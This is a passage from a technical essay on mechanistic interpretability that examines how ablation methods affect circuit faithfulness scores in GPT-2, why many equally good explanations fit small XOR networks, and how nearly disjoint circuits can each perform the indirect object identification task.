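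We can sort the changes by whether getting from one score to the other requires running the network again. If it does, the intervention or the inputs have probably changed, and so has the causal question. If we can compute both scores from the same saved outputs, only the summary has changed. Changes in precision need their own category, because a larger sample also requires new runs but estimates the same quantity.

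| Change in the test | Effect on the IOI score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Higher | The question: different connections removed |
| Resample instead of mean | Lower, clearly so only for nodes | The question: different replacement values |
| All token positions alike | Lower | The question: different activations ablated |
| Only sentences with the answer second | Higher than with the answer first | The question: different inputs |
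| More sentences in the mean | Higher | The precision, if the aim is the population mean |
| Ratios before averaging | Higher | The summary |

Zero ablation, which Miller and colleagues did not try on this circuit, would belong with the changes of question.

The many-questions view explains the first four rows well. The heads might do the task when all their mutual connections work but not when only the connections in the diagram do. These are separate questions, so their answers need not match. But they are not equally relevant to a claim that a particular set of edges performs the task. That claim should be tested by ablating edges, because a good score from node ablation shows only that a larger circuit, with all the connections between the heads, can do the task.

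The view is less convincing for the last two rows. The two ways of averaging describe the same interventions on the same sentences, so we learn nothing further about how the network works from the gap between 100% and 144%. A defender could say that one average measures the total logit difference and the other measures the typical sentence, but any two statistics measure different things. The size of the averaging set is less clear-cut. A researcher who deliberately specifies a mean over seven sentences is using a slightly different replacement value, but nobody seems to care about seven sentences in particular. They stand in for the population, and if the set is too small, the resulting error pushes the score in one direction, which averaging over more test sentences would not fix.

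None of this directly supports the underdetermination view, because Miller and colleagues changed the test but kept the circuit the same. They suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm, with another method. The IOI retest does not show this, though what happened with the compiled transformer makes it plausible.

### Are some ablations simply better?

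Alternatively, the scores may disagree because some ablations are bad measurements that researchers should stop using.

Zhang and Nanda argue against corrupting inputs with noise. They corrupted IOI sentences by either replacing the second "John" with "Mary" or adding random noise to that token's embedding. On clean sentences, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the name is replaced, they attend in the same way to the name that is now correct. With noise, they attend almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21). The noise removes information about which name is repeated, but it also seems to disrupt the mechanism that uses this information.

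Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the four heads that steer the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made one of the heads that detect repetition appear to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off distribution, in a state unlike any it encountered in training, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory, but they recommend replacing names or other key words instead where possible.

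They extend the worry to any ablation that feeds later layers unfamiliar values. Zero ablation is an obvious candidate, as with Yavuz's neurons. Mean ablation can have the same problem, because the average of many activations may not resemble any of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection but still validates its circuits with mean ablation. It reports that a stricter test, which uses activations from actual inputs, was much harder to pass, and argues that using the mean loses little.

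Resampling uses values that the component actually produces, but it may combine them in a way that no sentence would. A test of a circuit keeps clean activations inside the circuit and takes the activations outside it from another sentence. The sports example has a related problem, since every replacement came from a real prompt and still pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

Li and Janson take this furthest with optimal ablation, their name for using the least damaging constant. Let L measure how far the ablated model's output probabilities are from the original model's. The replacement for A is the constant

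a* = the value of a that minimizes the average over x in D of L(network on x with A set to a, network on x)

No input-independent replacement for A gives a lower expected loss than the best constant, a*. If we replace A with a random value that does not depend on the input, as in resampling from an unrelated sentence, the expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so they cannot do better than a* either. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

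For whole circuits, they learned the constants and the choice of edges together. On IOI, with circuits of 1,000 edges, the best loss they found under optimal ablation was 32% lower than when they took replacements from matched sentences with random names, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling from unrelated IOI sentences. On this measure, a small part of GPT-2 accounts for much more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

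Li and Janson also rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than that of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Under the other ablations, algorithms found circuits with fewer edges and a loss 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because people built the circuit by carefully studying the mechanism and it probably contains the important parts.

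That argument is reasonable but somewhat circular as a defence of the circuit, because it assumes that the circuit is about right, which a faithfulness test is supposed to check. A low loss also does not prove that the test is good, because the search fits the constants to the task and to the circuit. The constants cannot contain the answer to a particular sentence, but they may help the remaining heads work in a way that those heads do not in the intact model.

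Mueller and colleagues made a partial comparison, using one search algorithm with three kinds of replacement value. They scored the resulting circuits at many sizes, with 0 meaning perfect agreement with the model. On IOI in GPT-2, circuits found with corrupted inputs scored 0.03, against 0.29 with means, 0.30 with optimal constants, and 0.75 for random circuits. They had expected corrupted inputs to do best because the evaluation also used them. As with the compiled transformer, a search does best when its ablation matches the one used in the evaluation.

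They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check the edges directly. In this model the ranking of ablations was reversed, though the differences were small. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and corrupted inputs 0.73, where 1 is perfect recovery. To save computation, they learned the optimal constants separately from the circuit, so this was not a full test of Li and Janson's method. Still, because the ranking depends on how the ablations are scored, it is little evidence that one is best for every purpose.

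The off-distribution objection justifies discarding some results. If noise breaks the name movers, the outcome is a poor guide to how they normally work, even if we describe it as the answer to a different question. But several ablations are still defensible, and the choice among them depends on what a researcher wants to hold constant.

### When the choice of ablation matters less

Some conclusions hold when the ablation method changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined six tasks, including IOI, in five language models with up to four billion parameters. For each task, the study ranked the components on 1,000 examples, kept the top 10% for each example, and defined the circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. It then tested whether the circuit was consistent, meaning individual examples mostly used the same components, and whether it was specific, meaning ablating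 it hurt its own task more than ablating another task's circuit did.

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific. A median of 88.6% of each example's circuit came from the task's circuit, but ablating a task's own circuit cost only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy than ablating another's. Circuits of single neurons were the reverse, with 3.9% and 29.4 points. The study had used zero ablation to measure specificity, so it repeated the experiments with mean ablation:

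| | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation | Correlation between accuracy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.97 |
| Neurons | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 0.86 |

The conclusion was the same, though individual numbers changed. This is reassuring about zero ablation, but the check was narrower than Miller and colleagues' retest. The study held the circuits fixed and ablated each one rather than everything outside it, so most of the network kept its normal activations.

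The choice of replacement value may matter more when a test replaces nearly every activation, as the IOI test does for attention heads. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested small circuits by resampling everything else, then tried mean ablation. Under mean ablation, two circuits for the Python task, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, dropped to zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still got 92%. Circuits that withstood the change generally kept most of the network's edges, so less of the network was replaced.

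*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also ranked components with two methods, and the resulting circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. With the first method alone, circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Both methods estimate effects from gradients, so approximation error may explain some of the disagreement. But the first method estimates the effect of putting corrupted activations into a clean run, while the second estimates the effect of putting clean activations into a corrupted run. These effects can differ, as they did for the OR gate. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the disagreement comes from approximation error and how much from measuring different effects.

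A better experiment can sometimes make the choice of ablation less important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone worked poorly, and the scores depended on what replaced the head's output. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with noise and 0.753 with means. Ranking heads by their effect while other heads were also ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements. Backup heads do little while the main name movers work, so ablating them alone mostly measures side effects, which differ between replacements. Once the main name movers are ablated, the backups have a large effect whichever replacement we use.

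## A small XOR network in which every circuit can be checked

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so nobody can test every possible circuit in it. When a search returns one circuit that works, we don't know how many others would also work. In a very small network, researchers can find out by testing every circuit.

Consider an OR gate whose two inputs always agree. The network has one input x, which is either 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons that each copy it:

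h₁ = x, h₂ = x, and the output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5, otherwise 0

The output equals x even if we set either h₁ or h₂ to zero, so the path through either neuron is a circuit that makes no errors. The two circuits share no edges. We can't choose between them by collecting more data, because there are only two possible inputs and both circuits are correct on each. We also can't choose the simpler one, because the two are mirror images.

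*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formal definition of this problem. (Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics seemed to find a response to emotional photographs in a dead fish.) An interpretability task has three parts: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set E of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

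L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the network's actual answer to q, the answer e predicts)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has decided to ignore. If several tie, it is non-identifiable. In the two-neuron network, E contains the two paths, and the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the path is set to zero. L is 0 for both paths, so they tie.

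### Two ways to search for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues looked for ties like this in trained networks. Their main example is a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention in which each layer feeds the next. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. That makes 18 edges and at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of edges, few enough to check them all.

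According to Méloux and colleagues, a full explanation includes both the algorithm the network runs and the part of the network that runs it. Researchers can look for either one first.

In the strategy they call "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit as if it were the whole network, which amounts to zero ablation of the complement, and measured

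circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give the same answer)

A circuit is perfect if its error is 0. They then tried to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, treating activations above a chosen cut-off as 1 and those below it as 0. The reading has to be a consistent mapping, which means that translating the neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and then applying the gate gives the same result as letting the network compute the activation and then translating that.

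One neuron can be consistently interpreted as several different logic gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If activations above 0.25 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate, but if the cut-off is 0.75, it is an AND gate.

In the other strategy, "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm, such as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and look for neurons that carry out its steps. They test a proposed match with interchange interventions. They run the algorithm on one input, the source, record the value of one step, and insert that value into a run on another input, the base. They do the same in the network with the neurons assigned to that step. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

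For example, let the base be A = 0, B = 0 and the source A = 1, B = 0. On the base, the step A OR B and the output are both 0. If we replace that step's value with its value on the source, which is 1, the algorithm's output becomes 1. If a neuron carries A OR B, replacing its activation on the base with its activation on the source should also change the network's output to 1. This is ordinary resample ablation, except that we use the algorithm to predict the result.

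### Thousands of perfect explanations

Both strategies found far more than one explanation of the XOR network:

| What Méloux and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per perfect circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Ways to place two candidate algorithms in the network with an IIA of 1 | 159 |

Both of the candidate algorithms fitted perfectly somewhere, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

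As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are underestimates, because in these experiments Méloux and colleagues examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

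Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons for each gate. The decline stopped at about four gates. Training to a lower error made little difference. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The average number of algorithms that fitted perfectly hardly changed (2.70 without noise and 2.56 with it). Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

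### Harmless pluralism and real conflict

Méloux and colleagues do not object to explanatory pluralism, the view that one phenomenon can have many good explanations. They call two explanations incompatible only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or its location in the network.

This is the strongest case for the underdetermination view because it leaves few other explanations for why there are several circuits. Every circuit had to pass the same test on the same inputs with the same ablation, so the causal question did not change. Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit in the main example, so the results don't depend on where a search started or which edges it tried first. A perfect circuit makes no errors, so nobody had to decide how much error to allow. Unlike Yavuz's groups of neurons, each of these circuits can produce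 the whole behaviour alone.

The circuits conflict less than the counts suggest, though. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, and those two conflict no more than the two circuits for X-Proportion did.

Some of the algorithms are also the same algorithm written differently. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the results in detail. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted perfectly. Two of them are

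NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

These two formulas are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, the rules for moving a NOT across an AND or an OR. They use the same neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron counts as 1. The other two formulas are a similar pair. The remaining ambiguity is mostly about location, since either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could serve as A OR B.

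Many of the interpretations differ in ways that no ordinary input could reveal. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in this second network. The first two differ only in the output neuron, which is a different gate in each. The two gates give different outputs only when both neurons in the previous layer are 0, which never happens on an ordinary input under either interpretation. An interchange intervention could make both neurons 0 by inserting one neuron's activation from another input, and the two interpretations predict opposite outputs in that case. So both pass the test for a consistent mapping, but a more demanding test could reject at least one.

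There are therefore far fewer than 45,543 real alternatives, but still more than one. The two-neuron network has two equally small circuits that share nothing, and no relabelling turns one into the other.

### Do larger networks have the same problem?

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They could not enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 perfect ones in the part that runs from the first three-neuron layer to the output. Attaching any of these to the untouched earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the whole network. This is weak evidence about larger networks, because the 3,209 circuits differ only in the small final part.

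*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 study of small networks trained on Boolean tasks, examined what affects the number of equivalent circuits. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Training methods that encourage sparsity, or the use of fewer connections, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks relied on one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits, so a network with many circuits does not necessarily have many mechanisms.

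These trends point in different directions for language models. Their very wide layers should create more alternatives, but they also learn an enormous number of tasks, which may leave less of the network free for each. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why. There is some reason to think it doesn't. Yavuz found disjoint groups of neurons that could each change an answer, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under assumptions about local linearity, that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for one task.

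### Would stricter tests leave one circuit?

Méloux and colleagues found that adding a rule to prefer the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account.

Asking more questions is more promising. In the two-neuron network, suppose we also ask what happens when h₁ is set to zero. If h₁ alone produced the output, the output would then always be 0, but it isn't. Setting h₂ to zero likewise refutes the claim that h₂ alone produces the output. An explanation in which each neuron backs up the other correctly predicts the output in every case. So a wider set of questions can break the tie, as long as E includes this explanation.

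*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same research group as the XOR experiments, generalises this advice. It recommends more varied interventions when several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, as here, and restricting E when a method is so flexible that many explanations fit the same data. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, dropping questions never helps, because any explanation that answers the full list perfectly also answers a shorter one perfectly.

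*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series called "Which Circuit is it?", tried a wider set of tests on a small XOR network. Denoising and noising the circuit test its sufficiency and necessity. Denoising and noising the complement test what the post calls completeness and independence, where a good circuit is one whose complement makes no difference. (This is not the completeness that Wang and colleagues measured.)

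Several sets of neurons had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one of them had the highest score on both completeness and independence. Overwriting the rest of the network therefore revealed differences between these sets that overwriting the circuit did not.

The winning set of neurons can be connected in several ways, and the best of these variants had identical scores on all four tests, even though some were not contained in others. The tests therefore identify which neurons matter in this network, but they don't identify a single circuit if a circuit is defined by its edges, as it is in most of the automated searches. This is one network with four noiseless inputs, so the result shows that extra tests can help but not how often they will.

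### When any algorithm fits any network

Interchange interventions seem stricter than circuit error, because the network has to behave like the algorithm even when a researcher changes intermediate values in both. How strict they are depends on how freely the researcher can match the algorithm's steps to the network's activations.

In the XOR experiments, each step of the algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. But a network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers working on larger models often first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The map is usually a rotation, because researchers assume that the network represents each variable along straight directions. They swap values in the new coordinates and then convert back to the original ones. This method is based on causal abstraction, a framework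 in which an algorithm correctly describes a network if the two respond alike to matching interventions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The two most important conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some setting of each layer's activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to produce that output, so the researcher attributes to the network computation that the map is doing.

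Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They took a simple IOI algorithm that checks the order of the names and picks the answer accordingly, and matched it to open Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, IIA reached 100% even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. With a linear map, it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

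The flexible maps did fail one test, where IIA was low on sentences with names that were not in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues therefore think that generalisation to new inputs should be an important part of the evidence. Restricting the map helps too, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex it may be.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive theory of computation, almost any physical system implements almost any program, given a suitable way of translating its states. Many philosophers assumed that causal requirements would rule this out. The proof suggests that causal requirements are not enough if the translation is unrestricted.

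Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how such a map can join two unrelated directions in a layer. One direction separates the inputs, for example by whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The other changes the output, for example from "is" to "are". If the map links them, swapping the subject's gender changes the verb, as though the model used gender to choose between singular and plural. They trained a map that did this in a Pythia model.

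That result is implausible, but they found a more believable one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues had suggested in their benchmark that a model adding two-digit numbers might keep a variable for carrying the one. For 27 + 64, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation picked out a two-dimensional part of the activations that passed this test well. But removing that part reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated, as backup heads do in GPT-2, but the simpler explanation is that the model did not need this "carry" variable to add.

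This failure is different from non-identifiability, because a match could be spurious even if it were the only one to pass the test. But the two problems are related, since a test that accepts spurious matches will accept more matches.

### Is one explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control a network. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics without having to choose between them, because the two make the same predictions in different terms.

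The comparison works only if the explanations predict the same results for everything we might do to the network. In the two-neuron network, explanations based on either path predict the same outputs on ordinary inputs. But someone who wanted to disable the behaviour and believed that only h₁ produced it would ablate h₁ and find that nothing had changed, because h₂ can also produce it.

If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, running that intervention will count against at least one of them. If they predict the same result for every possible intervention, like the two formulas related by De Morgan's laws, choosing between them makes no difference to prediction or control. Someone who believes that the network really runs one particular algorithm may still want to choose, but would need evidence other than the results of interventions.

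On this reasoning, the XOR results show that the usual tests cannot single out one explanation, but they leave open whether another test could. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise treats identifiability as a property of the task and the system together, not of the network alone. Testing a wider range of interventions is difficult in large networks, because it takes more data and because researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal backup pathways that operate only in some contexts.

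## Nearly disjoint circuits for one task in GPT-2

Researchers can't test every circuit in GPT-2 small, but they can show that a circuit is not unique by finding one other that passes the same test. One way to look for it is to search again while avoiding the first circuit's edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search of this kind on IOI and eight other tasks. The search produced pairs of circuits that perform well but share few edges.

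### Circuits that have to work alone

The search extends DiscoGP, a method that Yu, Niu and colleagues introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024). They wanted circuits that work when the rest of the network is set to zero, because they think other ablations leave too much of the original signal in place. On IOI sentences, the cosine similarity between what an edge normally carries and what replaces it averaged 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for resample ablation, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. They also tested an IOI circuit that ACDC had found by patching activations. With the rest of the network set to zero, the circuit gave the right name in 51.6% of sentences, hardly better than guessing.

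Neither result proves that the other ablations are too lenient. Most of what an edge carries may be the same for every sentence, as it was for Yavuz's twelve neurons, and the small part that varies may be what identifies the name. ACDC's circuit was also tested with a different ablation from the one used to find it, and that kind of mismatch lowered scores on the compiled transformer too. Still, zero ablation adds a requirement, because the circuit must supply even the constant signals its components need. Some researchers call a circuit that meets this requirement a sheaf.

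DiscoGP gives every edge e a score l_e and converts it to σ(l_e), a number between 0 and 1 that is roughly the chance of keeping the edge. It adjusts all the scores together by gradient descent. The loss rises with the number of edges in the circuit, and when the circuit gives the full model's answer a low probability. It also rises when the complement (the edges outside the circuit) favours one answer over another, so the search trains the complement to fail at the task. Yu and colleagues added this last term because they wanted circuits that contain everything the task needs.

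### A penalty for reusing edges

To find a second circuit, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* adds one more term. If R is the set of edges already found and |E| is the number of edges in the network, then

overlap penalty = (1 ÷ |E|) × sum over e in R of σ(l_e)

total loss = fidelity loss + λ_s × sparsity loss + λ_c × completeness loss + λ_o × overlap penalty

The weights λ control how much each term counts. Keeping an edge from R now costs more than keeping a new one, so the search reuses it only if it improves the circuit enough to be worth the cost. For IOI, the researchers report this pair:

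| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.20% | 45.80% |

Of the 2,351 edges in either circuit, 96 are in both, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice the chance level. The circuits overlap most in the early layers.

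The two circuits share many nodes, although their edges are nearly disjoint. Circuit A uses 68% of the network's nodes and circuit B uses 73%, and the Jaccard index for nodes is 0.64. Random node sets of the same sizes would have an index of about 0.54.

A change of question cannot explain this result, because both circuits were tested on the same task with the same ablation and metric. Noise is not a good explanation either. The search is randomized, so chance partly determines which circuit it returns, but both circuits then passed the test. The result is therefore an example of non-identifiability in a trained language model, at least under these criteria.

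The researchers found similar pairs for grammar tasks and for completing Python documentation. They also ran the search without the penalty, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Right and wrong answers | Accuracy of the pair found with the penalty | Jaccard index with the penalty | Jaccard index with new seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mary / John | 100%, 100% | 0.041 | 0.185 |
| "Margaret is describing" | herself / himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 0.062 | 0.210 |
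| "Ruth wasn't discussing" | herself / themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 0.053 | 0.211 |
| "This woman sees these" | eyes / eye | 100%, 96.2% | 0.058 | 0.228 |
| Python documentation | next parameter / earlier parameter | 98.9%, 100% | 0.110 | 0.213 |

The last column shows that circuits from the same search differ a great deal even without a penalty for overlap. The column before it shows a case closer to the extreme, because circuits A and B have the lowest overlap of any IOI pair found with the penalty. In a longer series of runs, the first two IOI circuits had an index of 0.129.

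### Twenty circuits and eleven common edges

That series had 20 searches for each task. With the penalty, the IOI circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every circuit. The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M and found 39 common edges, although its IOI circuits averaged more than 2,000 edges and only 80% accuracy.

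*All Circuits Lead to Rome* takes the shrinking intersection as evidence that the task has no common core. I think this evidence is more ambiguous. Adding another circuit can never enlarge the intersection, so if circuits vary at all, it will probably be small after 20 runs. If the 20 circuits were random sets of edges, we would expect no edge to appear in all of them and about 14,300 to appear in at least one. The actual union is about half that size, so the searches repeatedly select edges from the same part of the network. Despite attempts to avoid reusing edges, 11 appeared in all 20 circuits, and that number had stopped falling by the sixteenth run.

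### Other search methods

ACDC considers edges one at a time, and the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. When the researchers shuffled that order, they got different IOI circuits. Conmy and colleagues had already noticed that the order matters. With resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy, and 174 edges, about half of a typical circuit, appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and 88% accuracy, and 302 edges appeared in every run.

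Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from gradients and keeps the k edges with the highest scores. Its circuits changed when the researchers changed the names in the IOI sentences, and the overlap fell as k grew. This is weaker evidence that several good circuits exist, because sentences with different names are another sample from the same population and the changes may just be noise in the estimates. The circuits also performed relatively poorly.

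The results for edge pruning are more informative. This method learns which edges to keep, as DiscoGP does, but replaces the others with activations from corrupted inputs or with averages. Its usual loss compares the circuit's probabilities with the full model's over the whole vocabulary. The researchers also tried a loss that considers only the task's answer:

| Task | What the loss considers | Lowest Jaccard index between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Average edges | Average accuracy |
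|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The task's answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | The whole distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Python documentation | The task's answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Python documentation | The whole distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

On IOI, the minimum overlap is about five times as high when circuits have to match the whole distribution. Those circuits are also larger, but two random sets of 499 edges would have an overlap index below 0.01, so size explains little of the difference.

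*All Circuits Lead to Rome* attributes the higher overlap to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. The overlap could also be higher because fewer circuits pass a stricter test. To count as accurate, a circuit only has to rank "Mary" above "John", by any amount. GPT-2's average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. A circuit that made the odds 1.01 to 1 on every sentence would also score 100%, even if it gave some third word a far higher probability than either name. DiscoGP's loss rewards more confidence than that, but it does not require the circuit to be as confident as the full model.

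Yu and colleagues defend accuracy by arguing that a circuit for one task should not be penalized for failing at others. That is reasonable for words unrelated to the choice between the names, but how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" is surely part of the task. Researchers could test this by requiring a circuit to match the full model's logit difference on each sentence, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Several circuits may still pass a stricter test. Even when the loss covered the whole output distribution, the two least similar IOI circuits shared only about a third of their combined edges.

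### A circuit with three edges

The researchers also asked whether any edge is indispensable. They took the edges common to many IOI circuits and kept those that lay on a path from input to output. With 11 edges left, the circuit still picked the right name more than 90% of the time. They then searched exhaustively for the smallest part of it that worked, and found a circuit with just three edges that was right 86.7% of the time:

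input → first MLP layer → value input of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is in layer 10, and its value input determines what it copies, not where it attends. Finding it here is surprising because Wang and colleagues had identified it as a negative name mover, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact network. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. They also traced tokens through the first MLP layer and then the head's value path, which is the route in the three-edge circuit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most.

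This suggests how three edges can solve IOI. With its other inputs at zero, the head has no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token so far. It then lowers each name's logit in proportion to how often the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not propose this explanation, and it needs testing. If it is right, the circuit gets the answer differently from the intact network, where the head attends mainly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely.

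To see whether the full network needs these edges, the researchers removed them in every combination and left everything else in place:

| Edges removed | Accuracy of the full network |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The network can still do the task without any one of these edges, but not without two of them, at least under zero ablation. Removing edges one at a time would not reveal this dependence, just as it would not reveal the inputs to an OR gate.

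The figure of 31% is odd because guessing between two names would give 50%. The network now ranks the wrong name higher in more than two thirds of sentences, so it has not simply lost the relevant information. Something is pushing it towards the wrong answer, perhaps what Li and Janson call spoofing. The edges also do not behave like links in a chain, where cutting one does as much damage as cutting all three. So the damage from removing two edges must come from something other than losing the path that the edges form in isolation.

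As a group, the three edges are harder to do without. Removing them from other IOI circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers banned them from the search, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when they split the task by name order, searching separately on sentences where the answer is the first name and sentences where it is the second. They conclude that the three edges seem indispensable only if we treat IOI as a single task.

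But the split may have made the task easier. If the answer is always the second name, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the second name, without detecting which name repeats. The two searches use different inputs, so they test different things. Success on the separate halves is weak evidence that GPT-2 could do the whole task without these edges.

### Why different edges might add up to the same answer

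*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose six edges add 1.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6 to the logit difference. The first three add 2.6 and the last three add 2.5, so two circuits with no shared edges favor the right name by almost the same margin. The number of subsets grows so quickly with the number of edges that near-matches like this may be hard to avoid.

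The proof begins by assuming that edges act additively, meaning that on any sentence, a circuit's logits are a fixed reference plus the sum of its edges' contributions, with a small error. One edge's contributions to every relevant logit on every sentence form a vector with D entries, where D is the number of sentences times the number of relevant logits. The sums of these vectors for the two circuits have to match in all D entries.

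Next comes a counting argument. Consider all the circuits with s edges. If no entry is larger than B in either direction, every sum lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into intervals of width δ for each entry gives at most

K = (⌈2sB ÷ δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their sums differ by at most δ in every entry. To guarantee that the two also have little overlap, the average cell must contain more circuits than could all overlap heavily with one another.

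Finally, the small differences that remain don't affect accuracy if the full model's margin is large enough. Suppose its preferred answer has a logit at least γ higher than every other answer's on every sentence. A circuit that changes each logit by less than γ/2 will then give the same answers and have the same accuracy.

The proof is weakest between its last two steps. The counting argument shows that two circuits resemble each other, but not that either resembles the full model, because two circuits that failed in the same way would also share a cell. To rule this out, the proof assumes that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's, which is most of what faithfulness means.

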